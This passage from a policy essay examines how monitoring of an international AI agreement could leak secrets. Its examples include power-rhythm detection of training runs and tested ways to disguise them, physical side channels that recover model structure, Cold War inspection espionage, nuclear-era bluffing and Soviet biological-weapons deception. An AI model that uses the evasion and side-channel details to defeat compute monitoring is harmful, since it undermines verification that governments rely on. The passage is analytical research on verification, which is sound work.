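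The KGB also used recruited agents, front companies and illegal purchases, so the visits account for only part of what it obtained. Once the US knew what the Soviets wanted, the CIA arranged for them to receive some of the items with hidden flaws. Thomas Reed, a former Air Force secretary, claimed in 2004 that doctored software had caused a huge explosion on a Siberian gas pipeline in 1982, but nobody has confirmed this independently.

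### Who gained, and what they lost

| Case | Who gained from spying | What happened to the arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| **Open Skies, 1955** | Nobody through the plan; the United States took its photographs without permission | The Soviet Union rejected it |
| **Test-ban inspections, 1963** | Nobody | The superpowers agreed a narrower treaty without inspectors, which is still in force |
| **UNSCOM in Iraq** | The United States, moderately by its own account | It collapsed, and Iraq had no UN weapons inspections for almost four years |
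| **The IAEA in Iran** | Nobody, on the public evidence | It survives on paper, with access to very little |
| **Détente visits** | The Soviet Union | Washington let several agreements lapse in 1982, mainly over the crackdown in Poland, and later revived some |

The Soviet Union probably did best out of this kind of spying. It obtained useful technology at little risk, and the visits went on for years because the Americans valued them for other reasons. The United States did much worse in Iraq. It gained some extra detail about a regime it was already watching closely, but helped to discredit the inspectors, who were the only people who could have shown that Iraq had disarmed. Without them, American estimates of Iraqi weapons relied even more on assumption.

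Inspectors also had trouble keeping their own secrets. Iraq listened to UNSCOM's supposedly secure telephone calls and obtained its faxes. By early 1998 it knew that the inspectors were working with Israeli intelligence, which confirmed some of its suspicions almost a year before the newspapers did.

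## What could a foreign monitor learn from watching AI data centres?

A monitor checking an AI agreement would probably spend less time touring buildings than the inspectors in Iraq did, and more time reading data. Daley considers a pact under which the United States and China would declare large training runs in advance and let a joint body monitor them. To check compliance, each side might want lists of sites, counts of chips, power readings, network records, training logs and interviews with staff. These would help show whether the other side was keeping its promise, but they would also reveal information that the monitor did not need for that purpose.

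### Sites and chips

A list of data centres shows where a forbidden training run could take place, and a count of the chips shows whether the state has enough compute for one. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends tracking chips through the supply chain instead of relying on detecting secret data centres, which may be hard. Inspectors would count the chips at each declared site and install cameras to make sure none are removed.

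The list of monitored sites might have to be very long. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a treaty that would forbid anyone to keep the equivalent of more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored sites. The list would then cover almost every serious cluster in the country, including those of the armed forces and intelligence agencies. If it included a naval base, a rival would learn, without visiting, that the navy had AI chips there. Scher and colleagues accept that verification could leak sensitive information, but they consider a race to superintelligence more dangerous.

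Repeated chip counts reveal more than a single count. Suppose a site has 20,000 chips in January and 80,000 in April. A rival that counts them both times learns that the state can install about 20,000 chips a month there, which helps it estimate how fast the state could expand in a crisis. If another site keeps thousands of chips in storage for half a year, the bottleneck is probably electricity or cooling, and a rival that wanted to slow the country down would know to target them.

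### Power

A power meter can help show whether a site is training a model or answering users' questions. In training, thousands of chips calculate at the same time and then exchange results, about once a second, so the site's power use rises and falls in a fairly regular rhythm. Chips that answer questions don't share a rhythm like this.

*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) tested this idea on simulated readings. Five minutes of data from a meter taking two readings a second was enough to detect at least 96 per cent of training runs, with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. The paper also tested eight ways of hiding the rhythm. Only extreme variation in the amount of work per step defeated the detector, though a full day of readings was still enough to catch at least 87 per cent of those runs. In small-scale training, an operator using this method needed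 1.9 to 3.7 times as much compute to get an equally good model. Nobody has yet repeated the test with readings from a real AI data centre.

The rhythm also depends on the size of the model and how the engineers have connected the chips, and it slows when chips overheat or the network is congested. Kimpson and colleagues did not try to work out these details from the readings, but a rival's analysts would probably try. Even if they failed, they could see when runs started and stopped, and how often the cluster broke down.

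A sensor closer to the chips could reveal much more. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200 and took 10 million readings a second. They could tell training, answering questions and non-AI work apart with 97 per cent accuracy. They also note that other researchers have used physical signals of this kind to recover the structure and weights of models, and users' text. *Energon* (2025) found that power patterns differed between language models, depending on features such as the number of layers. Recovering a frontier model that runs across thousands of chips would presumably be much harder, but a state could not safely assume it was impossible.

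### Traffic, logs and staff

A power meter cannot show whether a cluster ran only the jobs its owner declared. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests network taps, which record a random sample of the data passing between chips or servers, so that a monitor can compare the sample with the declared work. A monitor that could read this data directly might see parts of the model or the code.

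Encryption would not hide everything. In *NVBleed* (2025), a spy program worked out which application or AI model was running by watching activity on the links between chips, without reading the data. *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* (2026) examines how the timing of encrypted replies can help an eavesdropper identify the model, the type of question and the task a team of AI agents is working on. A rival might use similar clues to identify which data centres work for the military.

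Training logs help a monitor check that a declared run happened as described. The monitor could rerun random segments on a secure computer and compare the results. Baker and colleagues point out that this would require storing the training data or users' prompts, which might include medical records or classified intelligence. Logs also record how efficiently the engineers use their chips, which outside analysts otherwise have to guess. Even bare totals can be informative. If a laboratory carries out a dozen short runs and then a very long one, it has probably finished testing a new method and started building its next model.

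Interviews can uncover projects that leave few traces in the data. Barnett suggests tracking leading researchers and asking them regularly about their work, because relatively few people can advance the most capable models and a secret project would struggle to recruit them unnoticed. Baker and colleagues would check that a state had sent the right people by looking at their publications and social media, and by testing whether they knew what their job requires. The monitor would then have a list of the country's most important AI scientists and a good idea of what each one does. A foreign intelligence service could use that list to decide whom to recruit.

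### Why old data becomes more revealing

A state that hands over data has to consider what its rival could learn from that data later as well as now. Daley expects that better AI will find patterns across power readings, satellite images, job advertisements, publications and chip deliveries, even if each source reveals little by itself.

Kimpson and colleagues provide a small example. Older methods look for a rhythm at one fixed frequency, and an operator could defeat them in 88 per cent of five-minute windows by varying the work in each step, without slowing its training. The new method follows the rhythm as it changes, and only much more extreme variation defeats it. A state that disguised its training this way in 2025 and handed over the readings might therefore find in 2026 that the new method could detect the training in them.

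Old data can also become easier to interpret when analysts learn what the chips were doing at the time. Scher and Thiergart think it would be hard to classify a rival's computing jobs from power use alone, but easier if the monitor had temporary access to the code and could match known jobs to power readings. A company's announcement that it trained a certain model at a certain site in March might help in a similar but less precise way.

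Some secrets lose their value over time, which limits how far the danger grows. A list of overheating chips matters little once the owner has replaced them, but the location of a military site may stay sensitive for decades. Baker and colleagues suggest keeping sensitive data in the owner's country, and for only a few days. That would protect records the owner stores for later checks, but not anything the monitor has already copied.

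### Daley's loop

These fears drive the loop Daley describes, in which a state restricts its data, and its rival grows more doubtful and demands more access. Better AI analysis strengthens the fears because the state can no longer tell how much its data reveals and has to assume the worst.

Daley offers no measurements to support this argument. Whether the loop gets out of control depends on how strongly each side reacts, which nobody knows. Suppose a state withholds 100 records. For every 10 records it withholds, its rival demands 8 new ones, and for every 10 new records demanded, the state withholds another 5. It will then withhold 40 more records in the next round, 16 in the one after, and about 167 in all. The two sides would still have an arrangement, though a worse one. If the state instead withheld 15 records for every 10 demanded, each round would be 1.2 times as large as the last,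 and the talks would probably collapse.

The most promising way to break the loop is to collect less detail. Gargiulo and Kulp found that their detector worked almost as well with 256 times fewer readings, so a monitor may not need the most detailed ones. They did not test whether the coarser readings still revealed a model's structure, which is what would worry its owner. Daley proposes separating the answer about compliance from everything else, which he calls filterability. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) propose network taps that record only short codes.

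If power readings are ambiguous, the monitor could also use interviews, which might resolve its doubts without a closer look at the chips but would reveal other secrets. Barnett mentions a blunter option, in which a state switches off its AI chips and lets inspectors confirm that the chips have no power. This reveals very little about anyone's methods, but the state gives up all the income and knowledge it could have gained by using the chips.

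Joint testing could also make it harder for opponents of a deal to exploit doubt. Daley wants experts from both sides to test the monitoring equipment together before governments commit to positions, as scientists did for the treaty banning all nuclear tests. That work took two decades, which is far too slow for AI. Daley expects such measures to slow the loop but not stop it.

### Declared sites as targets

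A list of sites can also help an attacker. On 1 March 2026, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and debris from another strike damaged a third in Bahrain, according to RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*. Kahn (2026) reported that the attacks disrupted banking and payments. In October, Ukrainian drones knocked out three data centres owned by the Russian internet company Yandex. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk* explains that these data centres housed supercomputers built with American chips that Russia cannot easily replace.

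Neither attacker needed an AI treaty to find its targets, because large commercial data centres are hard to hide. Monitoring would mainly help an attacker choose among them. It could show which site was training the most advanced model, which building held the chips and when a long training run was nearly finished. Developers save copies of a model during training, so an attack might not destroy all their work, but they would still lose the chips. Information gathered for inspections can also reach bomber pilots, as happened with UNSCOM's folders on Iraqi buildings.

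States could avoid revealing some of this information. Scher and Thiergart describe chips that would let a monitor verify their rough location by timing their responses to signals from servers around the world. The monitor could confirm that the chips were still in the country without learning which building they were in. But the owner might be able to fake the responses unless the chips were much better protected against tampering than today's chips are.

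### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that this vulnerability could help keep the peace. They expect any major power to try to stop a rival from building a superintelligence that could dominate it. The threatened state would spy on the project, then sabotage it secretly, then launch open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, bomb the data centres. If every state expected this, none would try to race ahead alone. They call the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the idea that nuclear powers avoid war because each could destroy the other.

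A nuclear power can hide its submarines because it deters an attack by being able to strike back afterwards. MAIM, by contrast, works by stopping a project before it succeeds, so rivals need to be able to see and reach the project. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore want states to build large AI data centres far from cities, where an attack would kill fewer civilians. They expect satellites to reveal large undeclared sites.

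This means the owner must accept that a rival can wreck very expensive equipment. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) notes that security would have to fall within a narrow range, strong enough to keep dangerous models from terrorists and other private groups but weak enough for rival governments to see in and interfere.

In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold argues that chips and data centres are a poor guide to AI progress, because a new algorithm can matter just as much. DeepSeek's R1 surprised American officials for this reason. A state might mistake a rival's new cloud service for a superintelligence project and attack it. To avoid such errors, it would need to know about the rival's algorithms, but spying on algorithms is hard to distinguish from stealing them.

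Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that these dangers come from the race itself and would exist without MAIM. They have a point, since frightened governments may consider sabotage even without a written theory of it. But this doesn't show that revealing sites makes them safer. A list of sites makes an attack easier to carry out but doesn't help the attacker judge whether it is justified.

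Another objection concerns timing. *Refining MAIM*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, points out that MAIM assumes states can spot a dangerous level of progress and interrupt it. David Abecassis thinks self-improving AI could advance too quickly for that, perhaps within days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja reply to him that most projections put the time from fully automated AI research to superintelligence at months to years.

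Hendrycks and Khoja have more trouble with an argument from Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND. If the punishment for building superintelligence is losing the project, a state loses about as much by giving up as by being caught, so it may as well try. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat would still push the state towards safer methods and make it spend money on protection. But a well-protected project is also harder to monitor. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if cyberattacks and other sabotage stopped working, rivals would have only missiles left, and that MAIM would lose its targets once developers no longer needed large data centres.

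In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Oscar Delaney are also sceptical of the nuclear parallel. They question whether states could reliably retaliate, or even tell who had attacked them. This criticism is weaker, because sabotage can stop a project even if nobody knows who did it.

### How much can rivals already see?

Disclosure harms a state only to the extent that it reveals things its rivals could not have found out anyway. Large data centres need land, permits and a lot of electricity, and companies often announce them to attract investors and customers. Barnett used published research, not secret intelligence, to find that most AI computing power is in relatively few sites.

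| Type of data | What outsiders can often find out already | What disclosure could add |
|---|---|---|
| **Site list** | Where the largest sites are | Small, military and hidden sites |
| **Chip counts** | Rough estimates from power supply and purchases | Exact numbers, delivery dates and spares |
| **Power use** | The size of the grid connection | Changes from one second to the next |
| **Network traffic** | Very little from inside the site | Which kinds of work the chips are doing |
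| **Training logs** | Release dates and rough compute estimates | Efficiency, failures and unreleased models |
| **Staff interviews** | Names and published research | Who works on secret projects |

Listing the largest commercial sites would therefore reveal little to rivals, but listing every cluster of more than 16 chips would reveal much more, because satellites can't reliably find small clusters inside ordinary buildings. Hendrycks and colleagues may be right that monitors would notice a huge undeclared site, but Scher and Thiergart are also right to worry about smaller sites working together.

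The same disclosure can harm one country more than another. Arnold thinks American laboratories have been easier to spy on than Chinese ones, partly because Chinese companies have close ties to the government and the Chinese state watches its own people more closely. If so, Washington would learn more from a Chinese site list or staff interview than Beijing would from an American one. But Chinese companies have published the weights of many of their models, so Beijing would lose less by disclosing what those models can do.

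## When do states exaggerate their capabilities, and when do they hide them?

A state has some control over what a rival believes about capabilities the rival can't observe. Governments have falsely claimed to have weapons, and they have also hidden real ones. The choice depends mainly on whether the rival can do more harm by underestimating them or by knowing the truth.

### Cheap talk and costly signals

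War destroys things that both sides want, so there should nearly always be a settlement that both prefer to fighting. Fearon asks in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) why states sometimes fail to reach one. Suppose two states are dividing $100, and a war over the whole sum would cost each $20. If each has an even chance of winning, fighting is worth $30 to each on average, so both prefer any split that gives each more than $30. But if each is certain it would win, each values war at $80, and no division of $100 can satisfy both.

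Two states could clear up a disagreement by telling each other what they know. Fearon argues that they don't because each has private information about its forces, plans or willingness to fight, and a reason to misrepresent it. A state that exaggerates its strength may get better terms or deter an attack. States that rely on surprise have a reason to hide their capabilities, because disclosing them would make them less effective.

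Most of what rivals tell each other is cheap talk, meaning statements that carry no penalty for the speaker if they are false. In Fearon's model, state B announces what it would fight for, and state A then decides how much to demand. If tough announcements led A to demand less, B would make them even when it was bluffing, so A ignores them. In July 1914 the Russian foreign minister warned the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military action against Serbia. He meant it, but the German foreign secretary had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg", and the warning changed few minds in Berlin.

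A costly signal is more convincing because its burdens or risks would deter a state that did not mean it. Fearon's examples include building weapons, mobilising troops, signing alliances and making public promises that would hurt a leader at home if broken. Some of these are dangerous in themselves. Mobilisation, for example, persuades a rival partly because it makes war more likely.

### When a strong state would rather look weak

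Fearon's basic model implies that strong states would prove their strength if they could, but China hid its strength in Korea in 1950. It wanted to stop American-led UN forces from taking over the North, yet it moved more than 300,000 soldiers into the country in secret. In late November the UN command thought it faced at most 70,000 and launched an offensive, which the Chinese defeated. An open deployment might have prevented the battle, but it would also have exposed the marching soldiers to American air attacks.

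Slantchev (2009), in *Feigning Weakness*, models this dilemma. In an invented example, B may be weak or strong, and A can mobilise extra forces at a cost of 0.1 of whatever is at stake. Against a weak B, mobilising would cut B's chance of winning from 0.30 to 0.25, which isn't worth the cost. Against a strong B, it would cut the chance from 0.70 to 0.40, which is. A should therefore mobilise only if it thinks the probability that B is strong is greater than:

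*(0.10 − 0.05) ÷ (0.30 − 0.05) = 0.2*

If a strong B can keep A's estimate below 20 per cent, its chance of winning a war rises from 40 per cent to 70 per cent. To do so, it must demand no more than a weak state would, so it gets a worse deal if A agrees. Slantchev shows that a strong state will sometimes take that risk.

In Slantchev's model, B has no free way to prove its strength. Lindsey (2015), in *Military Strategy, Private Information, and War*, adds one and finds that states may still refuse to use it. Suppose B has a secret plan of attack that would succeed 80 per cent of the time if A prepared for something else, and 40 per cent if A prepared for it. War lowers each side's payoff by 0.1. If B reveals the plan, A prepares for it and they settle peacefully, with B getting 0.4. If B stays silent and A has an even chance of preparing for the wrong attack, B's expected payoff from war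 is 0.6 minus 0.1, or 0.5. Unless A offers more than that, B will keep its secret and fight.

Weak states can gain from secrecy too. In 1943 the Allies had no realistic plan to invade Greece, but they persuaded Germany that they might, which drew German troops away from the real target, Sicily.

Lindsey also describes a case in which proof did prevent a battle. In 1862 the commander of a Union garrison in Kentucky refused to believe that a much larger Confederate army surrounded him. The Confederates let him ride along their lines and count the guns, and he surrendered. They lost nothing by showing him, because they didn't need surprise to win. Lindsey's result suggests that even if states could easily prove facts about their AI computing, they would prove some and hide others.

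A state may also hide its progress to avoid a preventive attack. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the forum LessWrong that applies Fearon's argument to AI, argues that there is a significant risk of pre-emptive war before any state builds superintelligence. It attributes this risk more to the difficulty of making binding agreements than to bluffing. But if rivals would sabotage a project that came close to success, as supporters of MAIM expect, its owner has an obvious reason to make the project look slow.

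### Which capabilities are safe to show?

Green and Long (2017), in *Invisible Doomsday Machines*, argue that a state should hide a capability if it has no substitute for it and a rival could counter it cheaply. It can more safely reveal a capability that it could replace, especially if the rival would be slow to respond. In the 1960s the United States kept secret its ability to track Soviet missile submarines. After a spy ring told Moscow, the Americans needed years to recover even part of that ability. In 1983 the Reagan administration revealed that it had intercepted Soviet air defence communications, to show that Moscow was lying about how it had shot down a Korean airliner. The interception method was useful but not unique, and the Soviet Union would have found it expensive to change its radio procedures.

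Green and Long developed the argument in *Conceal or Reveal?*, an article about peacetime competition. Reviewing it in *Article Review 145*, Holmes (2020) points out that governments also want to impress allies and voters, and that they can show what a weapon does while hiding how it works. Soviet warships, with missiles and guns crowded onto their decks, looked more formidable than American ships, which carried better weapons inside their hulls.

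In the 1980s the United States apparently managed to let Moscow learn that its stealth aircraft worked while feeding Soviet spies misleading details about how. In 1988 the CIA had no evidence that the Soviets had found a way to detect the aircraft. Revealing a weapon can also make a rival waste money. Mahnken's *Selective Disclosure* describes how states do this to provoke competitors into buying defences against something they only partly understand.

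By Green and Long's test, a state can show off the general quality of its AI models fairly safely, because a rival can't cancel that quality by learning about it. It should hide a list of software flaws its models have found, because the software's owner could fix them. Rivals could copy a training method, so a developer has reason to publish the results and withhold the method, as Anthropic did when it redacted METR's assessment.

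### The bomber gap

In the mid-1950s many American officials believed that the Soviet Union was building long-range bombers much faster than the United States. Moscow's May Day parade in 1954 had featured one new four-engined jet bomber. During rehearsals for the 1955 parade, American observers saw as many as ten at once. The *NSC Briefing* (1955) of 27 April concluded that the Soviet programme was substantially more advanced than officials had thought. They had previously estimated that 50 heavy bombers would be in service by mid-1957.

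A Moscow air show that July alarmed them further. According to Arms Control Wonk (2012), the Soviets flew the same ten bombers past the stand six times. *The M-4 Bison*, published on the aviation site MiGFlug, instead reports that observers saw about 28 aircraft, from which the CIA projected a fleet of 800 by 1960. In 1956 Congress gave the US Air Force roughly $900 million more than President Eisenhower had requested.

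The CIA's *The End of the Bomber Gap* records that U-2 photographs taken that summer disproved the Air Force's claim that the Soviet Union already had almost 100 of the new Bison bombers. According to MiGFlug, about 93 were ever built.

Historians still disagree about whether the Soviets meant to deceive. Organisers of an air show might send aircraft round again just to put on a better display. American analysts had begun raising their estimates in April, after seeing ten real bombers. The repeated fly-past may have made the error worse, but analysts were already assuming that a few aircraft meant a large production line.

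### The missile gap

The evidence of deliberate deception is much stronger for missiles. The Soviet Union tested an intercontinental missile in August 1957 and launched Sputnik that October. In February 1959 Khrushchev announced that his country had organised mass production of these missiles. He was then demanding that the Western powers leave West Berlin, and that demand was more threatening if he could destroy American cities.

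Horelick and Rush (1965), in *Strategic Power and Soviet Foreign Policy*, compared what Soviet leaders threatened with what they could do, and treated their boasts as an attempt to win political gains from weapons they mostly lacked. Later evidence supports this view. Khrushchev's son Sergei recalled asking how his father could claim to be turning out missiles like sausages when the country had only two or three. His father replied that the important thing was to make the Americans believe it.

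The CIA has since declassified many of its own records. Bird and Bird, in *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, reprint an internal history by Leonard Parkinson and Logan Potter, which compares the estimate that American agencies approved in February 1960 with the number of launchers the Soviet Union turned out to have:

| | Actual launchers | Most agencies' estimate | Air Force estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
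| **Mid-1960** | 4 | 35 | 35 |
| **Mid-1961** | 4 | 140–200 | 185 |
| **Mid-1962** | 38 | 250–350 | 385 |
| **Mid-1963** | 91 | 350–450 | 640 |

Khrushchev's claims influenced these figures. By June 1959 CIA analysts had accepted as fact that mass production was under way. But the Americans also misled themselves by assuming that the Soviets would deploy their first missile, the SS-6, widely because they had kept testing it. The SS-6 was a poor weapon because it needed enormous support facilities and its fuel could not stay in the tanks for long.

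Money probably influenced the estimates too. The Air Force, which would receive much of the spending on new missiles and bombers, usually gave the highest numbers. The Army and Navy competed with it for funds and gave the lowest. In June 1961 they put the Soviet force at "a few" missiles, which was almost exactly right, but a low estimate would also have helped their case for funding.

The CIA's main difficulty was proving that the Soviet Union did not have a large missile programme. By April 1960 a working group had examined about 95 suspected launch sites and could confirm only the test range. One analyst calculated that a large programme would need up to 500,000 construction workers, yet nobody had seen signs of them. The Air Force could reply that U-2 flights had not covered much of the country.

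The first successful Corona satellite mission, in August 1960, brought back more usable photographs of the Soviet Union than all 24 U-2 flights combined. In spring 1961 Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel working for the CIA and the British, reported that the missile gap, the supposed Soviet lead in missiles, was a hoax. In September an expert panel concluded that the Soviets had no more than 25 working launch pads, and US intelligence agencies cut their estimate to between 10 and 25. The next month Roswell Gilpatric, the deputy defence secretary, announced publicly that the United States was the stronger side. The Soviet defence minister accused Washington of preparing a surprise attack.

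Khrushchev's bluff lasted about four years and did not get the Western powers out of Berlin. It also helped cause an American build-up that left the Soviet Union further behind. Robert McNamara, the US defence secretary, said in 1967 that the United States would not have needed so large an arsenal if it had known more about Soviet plans. The bluff explains only part of the build-up. Washington had started or accelerated about a dozen weapons programmes in response to the 1957 launches, which were real achievements, and it settled on 1,000 Minuteman missiles after satellites had exposed the bluff. By then American planners worried about what Soviet factories could build next. Many historians think the exposure of Soviet weakness also contributed to Khrushchev's decision to send missiles to Cuba in 1962.

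### DeepSeek's $5.6 million

In December 2024 DeepSeek reported that training V3, the base model for R1, had cost $5.576 million. It calculated this by multiplying 2.788 million chip-hours by an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour. Across the 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips it said it had used, those hours amount to about 57 days of training.

Outsiders can partly check the claim. Because DeepSeek published V3's weights, anyone can confirm that the model uses about 37 billion of its numbers for each fragment of text. Training takes roughly six operations per number per fragment, and DeepSeek said it had used 14.8 trillion fragments:

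*6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion = about 3.3 × 10^24 operations*

The main stage of training took 2.664 million chip-hours. If each chip can perform about 10^15 operations a second, DeepSeek's engineers got roughly 34 per cent of the rated speed, which is quite ordinary. So the cost is plausible, although outsiders have to rely on DeepSeek's own figure for the amount of training text.

DeepSeek's figure covered only the final training run. The company said the figure excluded earlier research and experiments. It also left out salaries and, because it was based on hourly rent, the capital needed to buy a cluster. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated in early 2025 that DeepSeek's servers had cost about $1.6 billion, nearly 300 times as much. Both numbers could be right, because the larger one covers the equipment for all the company's work, not just a single run.

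DeepSeek had stated the limits of its $5.6 million figure, but many people took it as the full price of catching up with American laboratories. They misread it much as American analysts had misread the bombers. On 27 January 2025 Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value. DeepSeek benefited from the misunderstanding, since a reputation for achieving more with fewer resources attracts customers and engineers.

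DeepSeek's chip count is harder to establish. Alexandr Wang, who then ran the American data company Scale AI, said in January 2025 that DeepSeek had about 50,000 H100s, which the United States had banned from sale to China. SemiAnalysis also estimated about 50,000 chips, but it counted the whole Hopper family, including the H800 and H20, weaker versions that Nvidia had been allowed to sell in China for a time. In June an American official told Reuters that DeepSeek had large numbers of H100s, while Nvidia said that DeepSeek had used lawfully acquired H800s. Wang sold services to DeepSeek's American competitors, the official was defending export controls, and Nvidia wanted to avoid tighter ones. DeepSeek would also have had good reason to hide any banned chips, since admitting to them could expose its suppliers.

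### Who says the rival is close?

People who make claims about the gap between American and Chinese AI usually want something from their own government:

- **Dario Amodei**, the head of Anthropic, wrote in January 2025 that V3 came close to American models that were seven to ten months older. He was arguing for stricter chip controls, which would also hold back his company's Chinese competitors.
- **OpenAI** told the White House in March 2025 that the American lead was narrow and shrinking. In the same submission it asked for relief from state AI laws and for freedom to train on copyrighted material.
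- **David Sacks**, President Trump's AI adviser, said in June 2025 that China was perhaps three to six months behind. He wanted to make it easier to sell American chips abroad.
- **Jensen Huang**, the head of Nvidia, told the *Financial Times* in November 2025 that China would win the AI race, and soon afterwards said it was "nanoseconds behind". Nvidia wanted permission to sell China better chips.
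- **Justin Lin**, who then led work on Alibaba's Qwen models, put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking the American leaders within three to five years at 20 per cent or less. He said this in January 2026 and blamed a shortage of computing power, which his employer would have liked to relieve.

A claim can be true even when the person making it stands to gain from it. Amodei and Sacks agreed that China was only months behind but drew opposite conclusions about selling chips, so a small gap doesn't settle the policy by itself. They may also have been measuring different things. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (Tran, 2026) cites research that found openly released models five to twelve months behind closed ones on benchmarks. The gap between open and closed models overlaps only partly with the gap between countries.

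Evidence about a country's chips can contradict evidence about its models. Suppose a Chinese company publishes models that match the best American ones but trains them on Nvidia chips in data centres outside China. The models' scores would suggest a small gap between the two countries, even though Washington could cut off part of the equipment used to train them. The company would be unlikely to advertise this weakness to investors, but American supporters of export controls would want to publicise it, as would anyone in China seeking more state help with chips.

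### What a released model can prove

No instrument can measure a country's AI ability from outside the way a satellite could count launch pads. Analysts mostly rely on benchmarks, which developers can prepare for. Pozniak and Sania (2026), in *The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap*, warn that test questions can leak into training data, so a model may do well because it has seen the answers. They also note that governments have strategic reasons to hide which models they use for diplomacy and intelligence, and how they test them. A rival may therefore know least about these models, which are the ones that matter most to it.

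Public release is a partial check on exaggeration. In April 2025 Meta announced that its Llama 4 Maverick model had come second on a popular ranking in which people compare chatbots' answers, but Meta had entered a special version tuned for conversation. The version the public could download came 32nd when the ranking site tested it.

But release is a poor check on concealment, because it shows only the minimum a developer is capable of. OpenAI, for example, could have kept quiet about o3 until long after DeepSeek had matched o1. A government could publish a good model to look open while its armed forces used a better one. Any official who wants to claim that a rival has a secret model can argue as the Air Force did about unseen missile sites, and nobody has an equivalent of Corona to check the claim.

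Tran expects countries such as Singapore, South Korea and India to gain influence from this uncertainty by certifying AI systems for both sides. They would still need access to those systems, which the developers might refuse.

### Costly signals in AI

In *Decoding Intentions* (2023), a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner ask how governments and companies could make their statements about AI more believable. They sort costly signals into four kinds:

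| Kind of signal | When the sender pays | Example in AI |
|---|---|---|
| **Tying hands** | Only if it breaks its word | A public promise to follow stated rules for military AI |
| **Sunk costs** | At the start, with no refund | Spending on systems to monitor computing power |
| **Instalment costs** | Repeatedly in the future | Continuing checks on data centres |
| **Reducible costs** | At the start, but it can earn the money back | Building models that people can interpret more easily |

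Anthropic's decision in 2022 to hold back its chatbot Claude has been read as a sign that the company was willing to avoid adding to an AI race. The signal was costly because Anthropic gave up a chance to be first in a very large market. But outsiders could not tell at the time how good the unreleased model was, and a company with a weak product might also have delayed it and called the delay restraint.

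These signals mostly concern intentions. A developer can show ability by letting outsiders use its model, which is hard to fake because a weak developer has nothing comparable to offer. But this access also lets rivals try to distil the model. Publishing the weights is more convincing, since outsiders can run the model on their own computers and know that nobody is secretly helping it. However, the developer can never take the weights back.

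## How was deception practised alongside Cold War arms control?

Khrushchev broke no treaty when he boasted about missiles he did not have. Deception is harder to keep up for a government that has signed a ban, because other states will question it, expect it to fill in forms and perhaps ask to visit. The Soviet Union kept up such a deception about biological weapons for about twenty years, and a shorter one about a radar in Siberia. The United States also deceived Moscow, with false weapons research and a plan to fake the result of a missile-defence test.

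### A ban without inspectors

In July 1969 Britain proposed a worldwide treaty banning biological weapons, which use bacteria, viruses or toxins to harm people, animals or crops. President Nixon ended the American programme to make them that November. *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014), testimony submitted to Congress, reports that the British draft banned research and provided for on-site checks, but American and Soviet negotiators removed both provisions. States signed the Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972, and it took effect in March 1975.

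Late in 1971, as diplomats were settling the text of the Biological Weapons Convention, the Central Committee of the Soviet Communist Party approved a huge expansion of the Soviet biological weapons programme. It wanted to use genetic engineering, then a new technique, to make germs that could defeat vaccines and antibiotics. When the Soviet Union ratified the treaty, it declared that it had no biological weapons.

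Because the programme was secret, it could not deter anyone. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) suggests that Soviet planners valued surprise more than deterrence, because an enemy that did not know about a new germ could not prepare for it. This fits Green and Long's rule that a state should hide a capability its rival could easily counter. By signing the treaty, Moscow also gave the impression that there was no threat to prepare for.

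The United States meanwhile tried to show that it really had given up biological weapons. It destroyed its stocks in front of journalists and began turning its main laboratories, at Fort Detrick in Maryland, into a cancer research centre. In August 1972 it let the Soviet health minister, Boris Petrovsky, look around. Petrovsky complained that the visit was superficial.

The tour had no visible effect on the Soviet programme. Officers of the KGB, the Soviet security service, kept telling weapons scientists that the Americans were still making biological weapons. They said Washington had moved the work to universities and private companies, a claim that no tour of Fort Detrick could disprove. Zilinskas thinks that senior intelligence officials knew the story was false, but that many scientists and officers may have believed it.

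### Biopreparat's cover stories

Much of the new Soviet programme took place inside Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation that answered to the military. The Soviet Union had a large industry making medicines and food supplements from microbes, so a few more institutes with big fermentation tanks did not look out of place. The programme grew to 40 to 50 research and production sites across several ministries. Some were kept ready to make thousands of tons of germ weapons within a year of an order.

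Leitenberg's slides for a book presentation at the University of Maryland (2013) describe how Biopreparat gave people different accounts of its work depending on their clearance. It told the public that an institute did civilian work, and about 15 per cent of the work was civilian, partly to make the story believable. It told staff with some clearance that the institute was developing defences against germ attacks, which the treaty allows. Only a small group officially knew that the purpose was to make weapons. At Vector, a virus institute in Siberia, 30 of the 4,200 staff were cleared to know this.

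Many others must have guessed what the work was for. Igor Domaradskij, a senior Biopreparat scientist, thought only a child could have failed to understand it. But scientists who guessed had no official knowledge to pass on, and the KGB controlled every institute's documents and communications. When *Pravda* reported that the convention had come into force, it did not print the articles that set out what was banned.

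### The Sverdlovsk outbreak

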